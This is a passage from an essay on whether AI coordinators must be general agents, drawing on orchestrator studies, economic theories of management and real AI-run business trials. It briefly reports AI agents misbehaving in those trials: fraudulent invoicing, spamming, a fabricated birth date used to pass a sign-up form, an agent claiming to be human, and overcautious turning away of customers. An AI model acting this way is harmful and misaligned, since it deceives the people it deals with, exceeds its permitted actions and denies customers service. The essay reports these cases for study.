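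Su and colleagues then replaced the models on the list with ones the orchestrator had not seen in training, the strongest of which was Claude Opus 4.1. The orchestrator still scored higher than any other coordinator they tried, with 22.0 percent on Humanity's Last Exam, 73.8 on FRAMES and 48.8 on τ²-Bench, so it had learned something about delegating beyond how particular models behave. But its score on Humanity's Last Exam fell by 15 points, because GPT-5 was no longer available. Claude Opus 4.1 scores 19.8 percent on that test with only search and code. With either list, the orchestrator scored about two points higher on the test than its best specialist did without it.

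*Learning to Orchestrate Agents in Natural Language with the Conductor* (2025) describes another small orchestrator, a 7-billion-parameter model that learned to write instructions for each worker and to decide which workers communicate. The orchestrator also outperformed every model it directed.

### Choosing among experts

A coordinator gains most from choosing well when its specialists are good at different things. Guo, Xue and colleagues (2026) measured the potential gain in *SciOrch* before they built an orchestrator for scientific questions. On one set of questions, the best single model was right 42 percent of the time. At least one of three models was right on 74 percent, and at least one of all the models they tried on 89 percent. Some of those right answers will have been lucky, but a perfect judge of the models' expertise could apparently have doubled the best model's score.

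Their orchestrator is another model with 8 billion parameters, and it can call 16 commercial models. At each step, it either sends part of the question to one of them or submits a final answer. Each call costs money, so the researchers trained the orchestrator by exploring a tree of possible steps, which lets many attempts share the same early calls. Suppose asking one model to read a graph leads to the right answer three times in four, and asking another does so only once in four. Each choice is scored by its difference from the average, which is one half, so the first scores +0.25 and the second −0.25.

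The trained orchestrator answered 56.7 percent of 240 test questions correctly, compared with 52.9 percent for Gemini 3 Pro, the best single model. Over five runs it averaged 55.2 percent, a lead of about five questions, which could be chance. It cost $10.42 for the whole test, compared with $5.97 for Gemini 3 Pro alone, although asking the same model repeatedly and taking a majority vote cost even more. Training clearly helped, because the untrained version got only 40 percent. But on the set of questions where a perfect judge could have reached 89 percent, the trained orchestrator reached 49 percent.

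Guo and colleagues also looked at which models the coordinator called. In six of the nine scientific disciplines, it called the best single model most often. The exceptions were astronomy, where it preferred Gemini 2.5 Pro to the more accurate Gemini 3 Pro, and chemistry and materials science, where it preferred Gemini 3 Pro to Claude Sonnet 4.5. Guo and colleagues attribute these exceptions to how the coordinator divides questions. A chemistry question may require reading a graph and then working out a reaction, and the model that is best at reading the graph may not be the best at answering the whole question.

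This explanation is plausible, but a coordinator that chose badly would produce the same results. The test had only 25 to 33 questions in each of these three disciplines. Some of the six matches are also weak evidence, because there were only three questions on energy and two models tied for first place in earth science.

How often a coordinator calls an expert may also be a poor measure of how much it relies on that expert. Ghosh, Nath and colleagues (2026) measured how sensitive an orchestrator's choices were to what each of its ten experts wrote (*Disentangling Intrinsic Importance from Emergent Structure in Multi-Expert Orchestration*). Many of the experts it called most had little influence, while some it rarely called were critical. A company's records of who attends the most meetings would be similarly misleading about whom it relies on.

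### Does a stronger coordinator get more from the same workers?

In *Multi-Agent Computer Use*, Koh, Salakhutdinov and Fried (2026) changed the manager of a team of AI agents while keeping the same workers, which all run on Qwen3.6-27B. The manager splits a job, such as planning a trip, into subtasks and records which ones depend on others. Up to four workers at a time carry out the subtasks, each on its own virtual computer, and the manager revises the plan as they report back. The table shows the percentage of tasks completed on four tests.

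| Test | One worker alone | Team managed by the same model | Team managed by Claude Opus 4.6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| OSWorld (desktop tasks) | 43.8 | 44.9 | 48.5 |
| Online-Mind2Web (web tasks) | 52.2 | 52.4 | 55.6 |
| WebTailBench (harder web tasks) | 20.8 | 23.8 | 29.5 |
| Odysseys (long web tasks) | 8.5 | 32.0 | 34.0 |

On the first three tests, most of the gain came from having a more capable manager. On the longest tasks, nearly all of the gain came from dividing the work at all, and a manager no more capable than its workers did almost as well as a more capable one.

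Much of a manager's value came from changing the plan. On 36 desktop tasks with a smaller worker model, the success rate was 25 percent without a manager's plan, 28 percent with a fixed plan, and 58 percent when the manager could make up to ten changes to the plan. This fits Helsley and Strange's view that founders need their skills for daily management as well as for evaluating specialists beforehand.

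However, good management did not make up for weak workers. Claude Opus 4.6 completed about 73 percent of the desktop tasks when it did them itself, but only 48.5 percent when it managed the weaker model. The first figure comes from a different set-up, but the gap is probably too large for that to explain.

Other experiments suggest that the coordinator matters more than the workers. *Can Small Agents Collaborate to Beat a Single Large Language Model?* (2026) tested orchestrators and workers of different sizes on GAIA, a test for AI assistants. An 8-billion-parameter orchestrator that reasoned before acting scored 23.0 percent with 1.7-billion-parameter workers and 23.6 percent with 32-billion-parameter workers. Letting the orchestrator reason first helped more than making it four times as large. In *OptAgent* (2026), a system for operating buildings, better specialists helped little under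 a weak orchestrator, because the orchestrator still chose the wrong tools or ordered the steps incorrectly.

These results may differ from Koh and colleagues' because the tasks were different. A better worker adds nothing if the smallest one can already do its part, but a worker's own ability matters a great deal when it has to operate an unfamiliar computer program.

Model size also did not reliably predict how well a model would coordinate. In *OptAgent*, small models chose the right tool 58 percent of the time in tasks that needed several agents, while medium-sized models did so 44 percent of the time. The medium-sized models tried to plan more but did it poorly, which led to unnecessary steps. *Recognize Your Orchestrator* (2026) found that most of the models it compared could not keep delegating coherently over many steps, especially those with limited working memory or a poor understanding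 of instructions.

A stronger model also helps when it only combines results. In *Agentic Aggregation for Parallel Scaling of Long-Horizon Agentic Tasks* (2026), one model read a weaker model's several attempts at a task and wrote the final answer. On one search test, it did better than perfect selection, which picks a right answer whenever any of eight attempts contains one. It must therefore have built some right answers from attempts that were all wrong, which a coordinator can't do by only choosing the best specialist.

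### A manager, or a team of equals?

Agents can also coordinate without a manager. *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (2025) compared a single agent with four kinds of team. In independent teams, the agents don't communicate, and a final step combines their answers. In centralized teams, an orchestrator directs the other agents and checks their work. In decentralized teams, every agent can communicate with every other. Hybrid teams have an orchestrator and allow some direct communication between workers.

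No structure was best for every kind of task. A central orchestrator helped greatly with financial analysis, which splits easily into separate parts, while decentralized teams did somewhat better at browsing the web. On planning tasks where each step depended on the last, every kind of team did worse than a single agent. This supports Ngo's point that some work doesn't divide cleanly. Koh and colleagues saw a milder version of the problem on Online-Mind2Web, whose tasks are mostly sequential. The team managed by Claude Opus 4.6 took 34 minutes for a typical task, compared with 19 for one worker, and its completion rate was only 3 percentage points higher.

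Some newer systems divide the work even when all the agents are identical. *ODSA* (2026) describes a system in which one copy of a model directs other copies and never attempts the problem itself. It keeps the whole investigation in memory, while each worker receives only the problem and its own instructions. This is close to the bounded roles that Drexler proposed. The copies have the same knowledge and ability, so the coordinator differs from the workers only in its role and memory.

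### What a small orchestrator shows

The model that became Su and colleagues' orchestrator scores about 3 percent on Humanity's Last Exam without tools. It is far weaker than the specialists it directs, so a coordinator does not have to match its specialists' ability. Weidmann and colleagues similarly found that human managers' decision-making skill predicted their value better than their skill at the work itself.

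But the small orchestrator is still a generalist, because it is a language model with shallow knowledge of many fields. It can recognize a chemistry question, describe part of it to another model, and follow the reply. In Lazear's terms, it is an entrepreneur who is relatively bad at everything. This fits his theory better than one in which narrow specialists coordinate equally well.

Orchestrators also seem to need a minimum level of ability. When Guo and colleagues tried a model with 4 billion parameters as the orchestrator, it couldn't divide questions into valid parts. The cause might be too little knowledge of the fields or too little general ability, and larger models usually have more of both. To separate the two, someone would have to train an orchestrator of the same size mostly on text from one field and test whether it could still direct work in other fields.

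These orchestrators also learn from marked answers, which founders rarely have. Someone who could hire the same electrician a thousand times, and learn each time whether the wiring was sound, would not need to know much about wiring. Lazear assumes that founders can't buy judgement, but developers with enough marked answers can train some of it into an orchestrator. The orchestrator mainly learns which specialists to trust. Guo and colleagues warn that their orchestrator does not check the facts in replies, so it can combine several wrong answers into a convincing one.

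*Beyond Monoliths* (Quirke, Oozeer and colleagues, 2025) proposes using separate models as "judges", each rating other models on one quality, such as accuracy or legality. A "router" would use these ratings to choose a model for each request. This would reduce the information the router needs, but somebody would still have to check whether the ratings were correct.

### An AI shopkeeper gets an AI boss

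Running a business can't be graded against a list of correct answers. In 2025, Anthropic and Andon Labs, which tests how AI models behave in business, put a version of Anthropic's model Claude, named Claudius, in charge of a small shop in Anthropic's San Francisco office. Willison, in *Project Vend*, quotes its instructions, which were to make a profit by stocking products from wholesalers and to keep its balance from falling below zero. Claudius could search the web, keep notes and chat with customers.

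Anthropic's *Project Vend* (2025) describes a Claude model that ran a small shop and lost money. Employees talked it into selling tungsten cubes at a large loss, and at one point it claimed to be a human in a blue blazer. In a second phase, Anthropic used newer models and added better tools, including software for tracking customers and a record of what each item had cost. The business expanded to New York and London, and losing weeks became rare.

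Anthropic also gave Claudius an AI chief executive called Seymour Cash, which set sales targets and whose approval was required for financial decisions. Discounts fell by about 80 percent and free items by half. But Cash approved about eight times as many requests for lenient treatment of customers as it refused. It also tripled the number of refunds and doubled store credits, which cost the shop the full price of an item, while a discount cost only part of it. Some nights, Cash and Claudius messaged each other until morning about "eternal transcendence".

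Anthropic thinks the shop may have become profitable in spite of Cash, its chief executive. Cash ran on the same underlying model as Claudius and had many of the same weaknesses, above all an eagerness to please. In Lazear's terms, Claudius needed an adviser with better judgement than its own, but Cash's judgement was the same.

Two other changes worked better. Anthropic made Claudius follow a procedure for new products, checking prices and delivery times before it promised anything. It also added a specialist agent to design and sell T-shirts and other branded goods, many of which made a decent profit. The specialist had its own customers and tools, so it needed little coordination.

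People still had to intervene in the business. Claudius and Cash were ready to agree a price for a large delivery of onions months in advance, until an employee told them that a 1958 American law bans such contracts. When someone reported shoplifting, Claudius tried to hire that person as a guard for $10 an hour, below California's minimum wage. Another employee persuaded Claudius that a colleague had been elected chief executive, and the organizers had to restore Cash to the post. People also approved purchases and stocked the shelves. At Andon Labs' machines in other companies, people do this kind of work for a fee, according to the firm's *Safety Report August 2025*.

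The improvement is real, but its cause is hard to identify because Anthropic changed the models, tools, instructions and management within a few months, and its employees gradually lost interest in demanding discounts.

### A year of simulated business

Simulations make it easier to compare models, because every model gets the same market. In Andon Labs' *Vending-Bench 2*, a model starts with $500 and runs a simulated vending machine for a year. It has to find suppliers, some of whom try to cheat it, and deal with late deliveries and angry customers. GPT-6 Astra currently leads with an average final balance of about $15,500, followed by Claude Opus 5 with about $11,200. The best models work steadily for the whole year and are good at getting low prices. Measured by model release date, the record has risen by about $800 a month.

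*CEO-Bench* (2026) simulates 500 days at a start-up, where the model has to handle tasks including pricing, marketing and budgets. Competitors raise customers' expectations, and demand rises and falls with the business cycle. According to the technology site The Decoder, only 3 of 14 models ended their best run with more than the $1 million they started with. Claude Fable 5 ended its best run with $47 million, Claude Opus 4.8 with $28 million and GPT-5.5 with $21 million. The strongest models wrote programs to forecast how many customers would leave and how much cash would remain.

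However, a coordinator in a simulation may not need to understand anything. *CEO Arena* (2026) put eight language models in competition with a fixed rule, also for 500 days. The rule ranked fourth, ahead of five of the models, and never went bankrupt, though its average score was below zero. It could do this well only because the researchers had already tried different policies in 75 simulated markets and found out which ones worked, much as Anthropic had worked out a procedure for Claudius.

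### Real customers

AI models have done much worse with real companies. Bottleneck Labs' *GPT 5.6 Sol Ran a Real Business* describes a 24-hour trial in which a model took over a working iPhone app with 61 users. It made sensible improvements to the code but spent most of the day looking for a way to reach customers. It gained five users, earned no revenue and lost $447.

In a second trial, Bottleneck Labs' *7 AI models ran real businesses* (2026), seven models each got a computer, $300 and an instruction to make as much money as possible. None had any revenue after 72 hours. After email providers blocked its mass mailings, one model billed strangers $12,431 for work it hadn't done. Another collected about 780 job seekers' addresses and sent them spam. Almost all the models chose to be inactive most of the time, one of them for more than 40 hours without a break.

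Andon Labs has run longer trials with human staff. In April 2026, it gave an agent called Mona, based on Google's Gemini, $21,000 to run a café in Stockholm. Landymore (2026), in *Researchers Put Google Gemini in Charge of an Entire Coffee Shop*, reports that Mona arranged electricity, outdoor seating permits and suppliers, and advertised for staff. It also bought canned tomatoes for a menu with no tomato dishes, and 3,000 rubber gloves. An Andon Labs employee thought Mona forgot earlier orders once they no longer fit in its working memory. By mid-May, the café had made $5,700 in sales and spent more than $16,000, some of it on setup. In November, according to Tuutti (2026), in *Mona, the AI running a Stockholm café, still can't turn a profit*, the café had fewer than ten purchases on most days. On many days, running the AI model cost at least as much as the café earned.

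Luna, an agent based on Claude, had $100,000 to open a shop in San Francisco, according to *World's first AI store manager*. It signed a lease, negotiated with suppliers and hired people. In August 2026, it recommended dismissing an employee who had been late for 17 of 23 shifts. *An AI store manager just fired its first human worker* (Stan, 2026) reports that someone first had to remind Luna of the attendance policy, which it had written and forgotten. People reviewed the decision and carried it out. *AI Boss Fires Human Worker For First Time At San Francisco Store* (Pandey, 2026) adds that such agents have trouble acting unprompted. A month later, Slashdot's *A Visit to San Francisco's AI-run Store* (2026) described a shop with no customers that was losing money fast.

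The newest trial used some of the best models available. On November 30, 2026, Andon Labs had Claude Fable 5.2, GPT-6.2 Astra and Gemini 4 Neon each start five online businesses, with $1,000 for each business. The models chose what to sell, built websites and bought advertising. They could also create agents to help them. All 15 businesses lost money, according to the results in Andon Labs' *Make Me a Million-Bench*.

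| Model | Sales | Average loss per business |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 0 | $89 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 11 | $203 |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 1 | $256 |

*AI Agents Ran 15 Real Businesses for 77 Hours* (Faisal, 2026) reports that Claude sold mostly permit reports for builders and same-day funeral programs, but spent more on advertising than it earned. About 1.7 percent of people who clicked on its ads bought something, compared with about 4 percent for a typical business run by people. Gemini needed the least help but twice made up a birth date to get through a sign-up form. GPT-6.2 Astra asked for human help 21 times and turned customers away because it read a rule about delivery within 24 hours too strictly. It came first because it had spent the least. According to *AI开15家真公司77小时12单无一盈利* (2026), from the Chinese outlet 新智元, Andon Labs says the model's conclusion that doing nothing would pay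 best came more from pessimism than from data.

Together, the 15 businesses took in $826 and lost $2,742, not counting the cost of running the models. Most people who started a company with $1,000 would probably also be losing money after three days, and Andon Labs did not run the trial with human founders for comparison. The café is stronger evidence of a real weakness because it has had more than half a year to find customers.

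The table puts the real-world trials side by side.

| Business | Length | Result | What people did |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's office shops, second phase | Months | Weeks at a loss became rare | Approved purchases, stocked shelves, stopped bad deals |
| iPhone app | 24 hours | No new revenue, $447 lost | Supplied a working app |
| Seven models with $300 each | 72 hours | No revenue, about $3,200 spent, mostly on running the models | Voided the invoices and closed the accounts |
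| Stockholm café | Since April 2026 | Still unprofitable in November | Prepared and served the food |
| San Francisco shop | Months | Losing money in September 2026 | Staffed the shop, reviewed the dismissal |
| Fifteen online businesses | 77 hours | $826 in sales, $2,742 lost | Did some tasks the models couldn't or wouldn't do |

### Breadth, judgement and persistence

Lack of broad knowledge doesn't seem to be the main problem in these businesses. A current model can answer questions about bookkeeping, advertising and employment law better than most shopkeepers could. But a model can know about many fields and still have unbalanced skills. The model that ran the iPhone app was good at engineering but could not find customers, so its engineering earned nothing, as Lazear's theory predicts for a founder with one very weak skill.

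The orchestrators and the AIs running businesses differ most in how they can acquire judgement. Su and colleagues' orchestrator learned from thousands of tasks with known answers. Claude's five online businesses made 11 sales in total, too few for even a very able manager to learn much from. When a business sells nothing, its manager also has few clues about whether the product, the price or the advertisement was wrong. Training on simulated companies might help, but simulations leave out much of this difficulty. In Vending-Bench 2, the type of business and its location are already chosen, and customers come without advertising.

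Persistence mattered little for the orchestrators, which finish within 50 turns. The café and the shop both suffered when their managers forgot what they had ordered or written. A better memory would have kept the café from buying some of its rubber gloves, but it would not have brought in more customers. Forgetting may be easier to fix than poor judgement, because the best models already work steadily through a simulated year of several thousand messages with the help of notes and reminders.

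Some of these failures may also have little to do with coordination itself. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) tested six models on real tasks from the research group Epoch AI, and none met the group's standard for its own employees. Models that can't yet do an employee's work well enough would probably also have trouble running a company.

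## Does broad competence at the top require a general agent?

Someone who has read about founders and chief executives might conclude that a general agent will have to run an economy of AI services. Written out in steps, the argument looks like this:

1. The people who coordinate specialists tend to be generalists.
2. They tend to be generalists because the job requires broad competence.
3. Coordinating AI services is the same kind of job, so it requires broad competence too.
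4. Only a general agent can have broad competence.
5. So the top coordinator of AI services has to be a general agent.

Step 1 is roughly true on average. Step 2 goes beyond the evidence, because breadth seems to help only some coordinators, and part of the pattern probably comes from the kind of people who want these jobs.

Step 3 is partly true. Lazear's founders need some knowledge of each field to judge the people they hire, while developers can test an AI service on marked tasks before relying on it. But it is still unclear whether a narrow system could do the coordinating.

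Step 4 is false. A language model has usable competence in many fields but no goal that persists after it answers a question. For example, it can answer a question about contract law, then one about rust, and stop.

A defender of the argument can replace step 4 with the weaker claim that the top job requires, besides breadth, something only a general agent has. The economic findings can't support or refute this claim, because everyone studied was a general agent.

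### Taking a leader apart

Human leaders combine at least five things that a company using AI could get from different places.

| Property | What the economic studies found | What else could supply it |
|---|---|---|
| Breadth | Modest and mixed links with founding, pay and results | A general model, or a team |
| Ability to learn and solve new problems | Higher earnings, and better results in some experiments | A model |
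| Authority | Little, because the leaders already had it | Owners, a board, or a rule such as a spending limit |
| Lasting goals | Nothing, because everyone had them | People, who state the goal again for each task |
| A stake in the outcome | Little, because nobody separated it from the rest | Owners, lenders or insurers |

A founder's functions may not work as well when they are separated. A founder who sees a problem can decide to spend her own money on it the same afternoon. If a model sees the problem but a board has the authority to act and shareholders have the money, all three have to communicate, which brings back some of the coordination costs that Becker and Murphy described.

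### The person who handles exceptions

Even the knowledge a leader needs may not be broad. In *Hierarchies and the Organization of Knowledge in Production*, Garicano (2000) showed why a firm might have workers solve the common, easy problems and pass the rest up to specialized problem solvers. This keeps the most knowledgeable people free for the problems that only they can solve. The arrangement makes sense when it is hard to find out who can solve a problem, because otherwise workers would go straight to the right expert.

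Ide and Talamàs (2023), in *Artificial Intelligence in the Knowledge Economy*, use a version of this model with two levels. Each worker has one project, which comes with one problem. Workers can solve a share *z* of the problems by themselves and take the rest to a manager. Each question uses up a share *h* of the manager's time, whether or not she knows the answer. With *n* workers, she gets *n*(1 − *z*) questions on average, which take up *h* × *n*(1 − *z*) of her time. She is fully occupied when this equals 1, so the number of workers she can serve is

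*n* = 1/(*h*(1 − *z*))

If workers solve 90 percent of problems and each question takes a tenth of her time, she can serve 1/(0.1 × 0.1) = 100 workers. Between them they get stuck on ten problems, and ten questions fill her time. If the workers learn to solve 95 percent, she can serve 200.

Suppose this manager can solve 99 percent of all problems. Working alone, she would complete an average of 0.99 projects. Her 100 workers would complete 90 projects without her and 99 with her, so as a manager she adds 9. Alfred Sloan, who ran General Motors, described his job similarly in 1924, saying that he worked on exceptions and that routine details never reached him. In *Knowledge-based Hierarchies*, a survey of work on such models, Garicano and Rossi-Hansberg report that early evidence has supported many of the models' implications.

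Knowing about exceptions is different from knowing many fields. The model ranks all problems on a single scale from easy to hard, and someone who knows more can solve every problem that others can, plus some harder ones. If 100 elevator mechanics all phone the same expert when they get stuck, she doesn't have to know anything about advertising or accounts, but she does have to know about the strange fault that turns up once in 500 repairs, which an executive wouldn't learn about by working in five industries.

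Exceptions can also involve several fields. An elevator might stop because a software update is incompatible with the building's old wiring, in a hospital that can't legally shut the elevator down for repairs. The head of electronics would normally handle a problem that lay entirely within electronics, so the problems that reach the top are more likely to involve several fields. The leader needs breadth to handle those, and how often they come up depends on the company.

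The manager in this model doesn't need any goals of her own. She just answers questions as they come, which is close to what Drexler calls a service. Ide and Talamàs note that their model doesn't cover where projects come from, so nobody in it decides what the firm should do. Nobody plans the work either, although planning seems to be a large part of real coordination. *The Management of Knowledge Work*, a study of architectural design teams, finds that managers specify and delegate the tasks at the start of a project and become less involved as it goes on.

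Planning and handling exceptions can also be separate jobs. In Garicano's terms, a small AI orchestrator that calls a stronger model corresponds to a worker who asks for help, and the stronger model corresponds to the problem solver.

### Putting AI into the hierarchy

Ide and Talamàs add AI agents to this economy. All of the agents have the same knowledge, and firms can rent them by renting computing power. An autonomous AI can carry out projects as well as answer questions, while a non-autonomous one can only answer questions. (Autonomy in this sense doesn't require lasting goals.)

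In the economic model, an autonomous AI that knows about as much as today's workers takes over routine work and moves some people up into problem solving. One that knows as much as today's problem solvers moves some people down into routine work. No firm uses AI at both levels, because a copy can't answer a question that another copy couldn't. But on Koh and colleagues' longest computer tasks, a manager directing workers that ran on the same AI model got far more done than one worker alone. Dividing a job lets each copy concentrate on a small part of it, a benefit the economic model leaves out.

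Computing power is plentiful in the model, so the rent for an AI agent equals what it could produce alone. The table shows what a human expert would earn by helping AI workers, if each question again takes a tenth of her time and a completed project is worth 1.

| Problems the AI workers solve alone | AI workers she can serve | Her income if she can solve every problem | Her income if she can solve 99.5% |
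|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 100 | 10 | 9.5 |
| 99% | 1,000 | 10 | 5 |
| 99.9% | 10,000 | 10 | None, because the AI knows more than she does |

As AI improves, the person at the top handles rarer problems for a larger team, and small gaps in her knowledge cost her more. An expert with no gaps would keep her income until AI could also solve every problem, but no such expert exists. Ngo similarly argues that a chief executive has nothing left to do once she can't improve on an AI system's work.

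A non-autonomous AI can also fill the top role in this model, because the job there consists of answering questions. Total output is lower than with autonomous AI because computing power that could have carried out projects at lower levels sits idle. The least knowledgeable people still do better with non-autonomous AI, because it helps them without competing for their work. In the model, then, autonomy is useful only for AI workers, not for an AI problem solver. But this result depends on the model's narrow definition of the top job. Real leaders also have to decide which projects are worth doing, and the best arguments for a general agent are about that decision.

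### Can anyone buy judgement?

*Risk, Uncertainty, and Profit* (Knight, 1921) distinguishes risk, which people can measure, from uncertainty, which they can't. A life insurer doesn't know which of its customers will die this year, but it can group similar people and predict fairly well how many will. Someone deciding whether to enlarge a factory has no group of similar cases to predict from, because her situation is close to unique.

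Langlois and Cosgel (1993), in *Frank Knight on Risk, Uncertainty, and the Firm*, think Knight made a deeper point than most economists have noticed. Before anyone can estimate the probability of each outcome, they have to work out what the outcomes might be, and in business even that takes judgement.

Knight gave two further reasons why people can't insure their business judgement. The first is that life is too short to establish how good someone's judgement is. By the usual statistical standards, it takes roughly 200 decisions to reliably tell a person who is right 60 percent of the time from one who is guessing. At five big decisions a year, that would take 40 years. The second is that an insured person has less reason to be careful, and an insurer can't see how carefully she thought.

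Contracts have a similar problem. A contract with a builder can cover what happens if it rains, but not an event that nobody has thought of. Langlois and Cosgel conclude that judgement is, for Knight, "ultimately non-contractible". They compare this with a modern theory in which owning a firm means having the right to decide whatever the contracts leave open. Klein (2009), in *Short Piece on Probability Theory*, also describes judgement as a kind of decision-making that people can't trade on the market.

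An AI service resembles a contract in that someone has to set its limits in advance. If no contract can cover judgement about unforeseen events, a bounded service probably can't either. A general agent seems better suited to such judgement, because nobody has to list beforehand what it should respond to.

A bounded service may also miss that something unforeseen has happened. In the hierarchy model, workers always know when they are stuck, but Knight observed that even the lowest-ranking worker has to judge when to go ahead and when to ask. Suppose the 100 workers don't notice half of the ten problems they can't solve. The manager then gets only five questions and has half her time free, while the firm delivers five faulty products without knowing it. Services that check only what their instructions mention could easily make this mistake. A system with a lasting goal has a reason to investigate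 things nobody asked about.

Human approval also takes time. Ide and Talamàs cite an estimate that AI models work 10 to 100 times as fast as people. If a team of AI systems works 50 times as fast, it loses as much work waiting a day for a signature as a human team would lose in 50 days, unless it has something else to do. If the person who signs can review only 10 decisions a day and the services make 10,000, somebody or something else has to choose which 10 she sees.

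### The hired manager

Knight's account of management weakens the case for a general agent. He asked who is really in control when a corporation hires a manager on a fixed salary, and answered that control consists mainly of choosing someone else to do the controlling. A foreman judges workers, a superintendent judges foremen, and so on up to the owners, who judge the head of the company. Knight thought that many good superintendents would make poor foremen, because judging people who understand a problem is different from understanding the problem. Rizzo and Dold (2021), in *Frank Knight and the cognitive diversity of entrepreneurship*, call this "judgment of judgment".

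Owners buy judgement, in a sense, when they hire a manager, but they still have to choose the manager and live with the results. The same is true if they put an AI system in charge, whether it is a general agent or a service they use once a week.

A general agent wouldn't supply the stake in the outcome either. Knight pointed out that only someone with wealth or future earnings to lose can guarantee other people's incomes. A company's AI system normally has neither, however strongly it pursues its goals. Later in *Risk, Uncertainty, and Profit*, he calls bearing uncertainty and responsible control inseparable. But control mainly means choosing who decides, so the owners can bear the uncertainty and keep control without running anything themselves.

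An AI model may be easier to judge than a manager in one respect. A manager makes too few major decisions in a career to be judged reliably by them, but developers can test copies of a model on 200 past cases in an afternoon, and the copy they deploy will have the same abilities. Evaluating a coordinator then becomes a bounded task that other services can help with. The results may still be a poor guide to the next decision, because it may be unlike any of the 200 cases and the model may have already read how those cases turned out.

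Breadth takes a person decades to acquire, but every copy of a general model has it from the start. Companies often use general models even for narrow work. Ide and Talamàs cite a survey of about 100 large companies in which 94 percent used existing general models and 6 percent were building specialized ones. They also cite 2023 tests in which GPT-4 did better than specialized medical models. If general models are the cheapest way to get even narrow services, the use of one in the top role wouldn't be evidence that the role requires lasting goals.

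People can supply the goals. Knight thought that a business has only one goal, making money, and that its managers decide only the means. Klein gives the people in charge a larger role. As Baylor University's *AI and Human Judgment* (2026) explains, he distinguishes original judgement, which includes setting goals and taking responsibility, from derived judgement, which works within limits that others have set. He thinks AI is excellent at derived judgement but incapable of original judgement.

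That may underestimate AI. *Inhuman Entrepreneurial Judgment and the Entrepreneur of the Gaps (2026)* argues that the claim AI can't show entrepreneurial judgement "is in the process of being falsified". But even if AI can set goals, that doesn't mean a coordinator has to set its own. Most human managers work toward goals that their employers chose.

People can also hold the authority without having the most knowledge, though this is risky. In a model by Dessein and Holden (2021), managers enjoy making decisions and may keep them even when uninformed. The organization can sometimes prevent this only by removing a layer of management. An AI service that ends when it delivers a plan has less to gain from keeping decisions than an agent with long-term goals.

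The weak point in the case against a general agent is that human authority can become a formality. Langenbucher (2024), in *AI Judgment Rule(s)*, expects many company directors to rely on AI output for difficult judgement calls. If they always accept that output, their authority is only formal. They may also get worse at judging it, since people learn judgement by making decisions. Baylor University's article warns that fewer people will get this practice as AI takes over routine work. Ide and Talamàs cite a study of investment banks that found junior analysts were already becoming more distant from senior partners because AI was doing work that used to involve the juniors.

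### Launching a bicycle helmet

Suppose a company that makes bicycle lights wants to sell a helmet with a light built in. It needs designers, a testing laboratory, a factory, lawyers and an advertising agency, and it wants the helmet in shops by September.

In June, an engineer reports that the helmet's battery gets warmer than expected, though it stays within the legal limit. The same week, a tester complains that the helmet smells odd after a long ride. Postponing the launch would cost $400,000 and a recall $10 million, so on cost alone the company should postpone if the chance of a recall is above 4 percent. The engineer estimates 2 percent. Nobody has sold a helmet like this before, so there are no past recalls to check that estimate against, and the decision depends on how much to trust the engineer.

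A human coordinator might hear about both the battery and the smell and realize that they could be connected. She can postpone the launch herself, and she will have to answer for it if she is wrong. But if she knows little about batteries, she can't tell whether the engineer is careful or optimistic. She may also be too busy with other products to hear about the complaint, and she may want to launch in September because her bonus depends on it.

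*A bounded planning service* would take the company's instructions and budget and return a plan, with dates, costs and the points where people have to decide. When something changes, someone gives it the new facts and asks for a revised plan. It may draw on more knowledge of batteries than the human coordinator has, and another service can check the engineer's estimate. The smell is a bigger problem because the battery is within the legal limit, so nothing in the plan calls for a review. A customer-relations service answers the complaint with a refund. Every service has done its job, and the helmet goes on sale. A weekly review of all the reports and complaints might have prevented this, but only if somebody had thought to ask for one.

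*A general agent* with the lasting goal of making the helmet a success could read every report and complaint as it came in. It might connect the smell with the battery, order another test and pause the advertisements before anyone was awake. But its idea of success might differ from the owners'. If it measured success only by profit, it might accept a 2 percent chance of a recall, while the owners would rather lose the whole season than burn a customer. It might also start developing a ski helmet that nobody wanted. If someone got hurt, the owners would have to answer for decisions they had no part in. And if it ran on a current model, it might sell few helmets, judging by the shops and cafés that such models have managed.

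| Part of the job | Human coordinator | Planning service | General agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deciding what counts as success | Can ask the owners | Needs people to do it | Struggles if its goal differs from theirs |
| Judging the engineer's estimate | Struggles outside her own field | Struggles if the case is unlike any it was tested on | Struggles for the same reason |
| Connecting the smell with the battery | Struggles when busy | Struggles unless someone asks | Does this best |
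| Acting quickly | Slow | Waits for approval | Fast, including when it is wrong |
| Answering for harm | Can do it | Leaves it to the people who approved the plan | Leaves it to owners who may not have known |

A lasting goal helps the agent notice the problem, but it doesn't help the agent decide whether to believe the engineer, which is the hardest question. That decision requires knowledge of batteries and of how reliable such estimates usually are, and the planning service could know as much about both as the agent does.

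The company could make the planning service better at noticing problems by running it every hour with notes on everything that has happened so far. The service would then behave much like the agent, except that it would stop unless someone renewed its task, while the agent would continue until someone stopped it.
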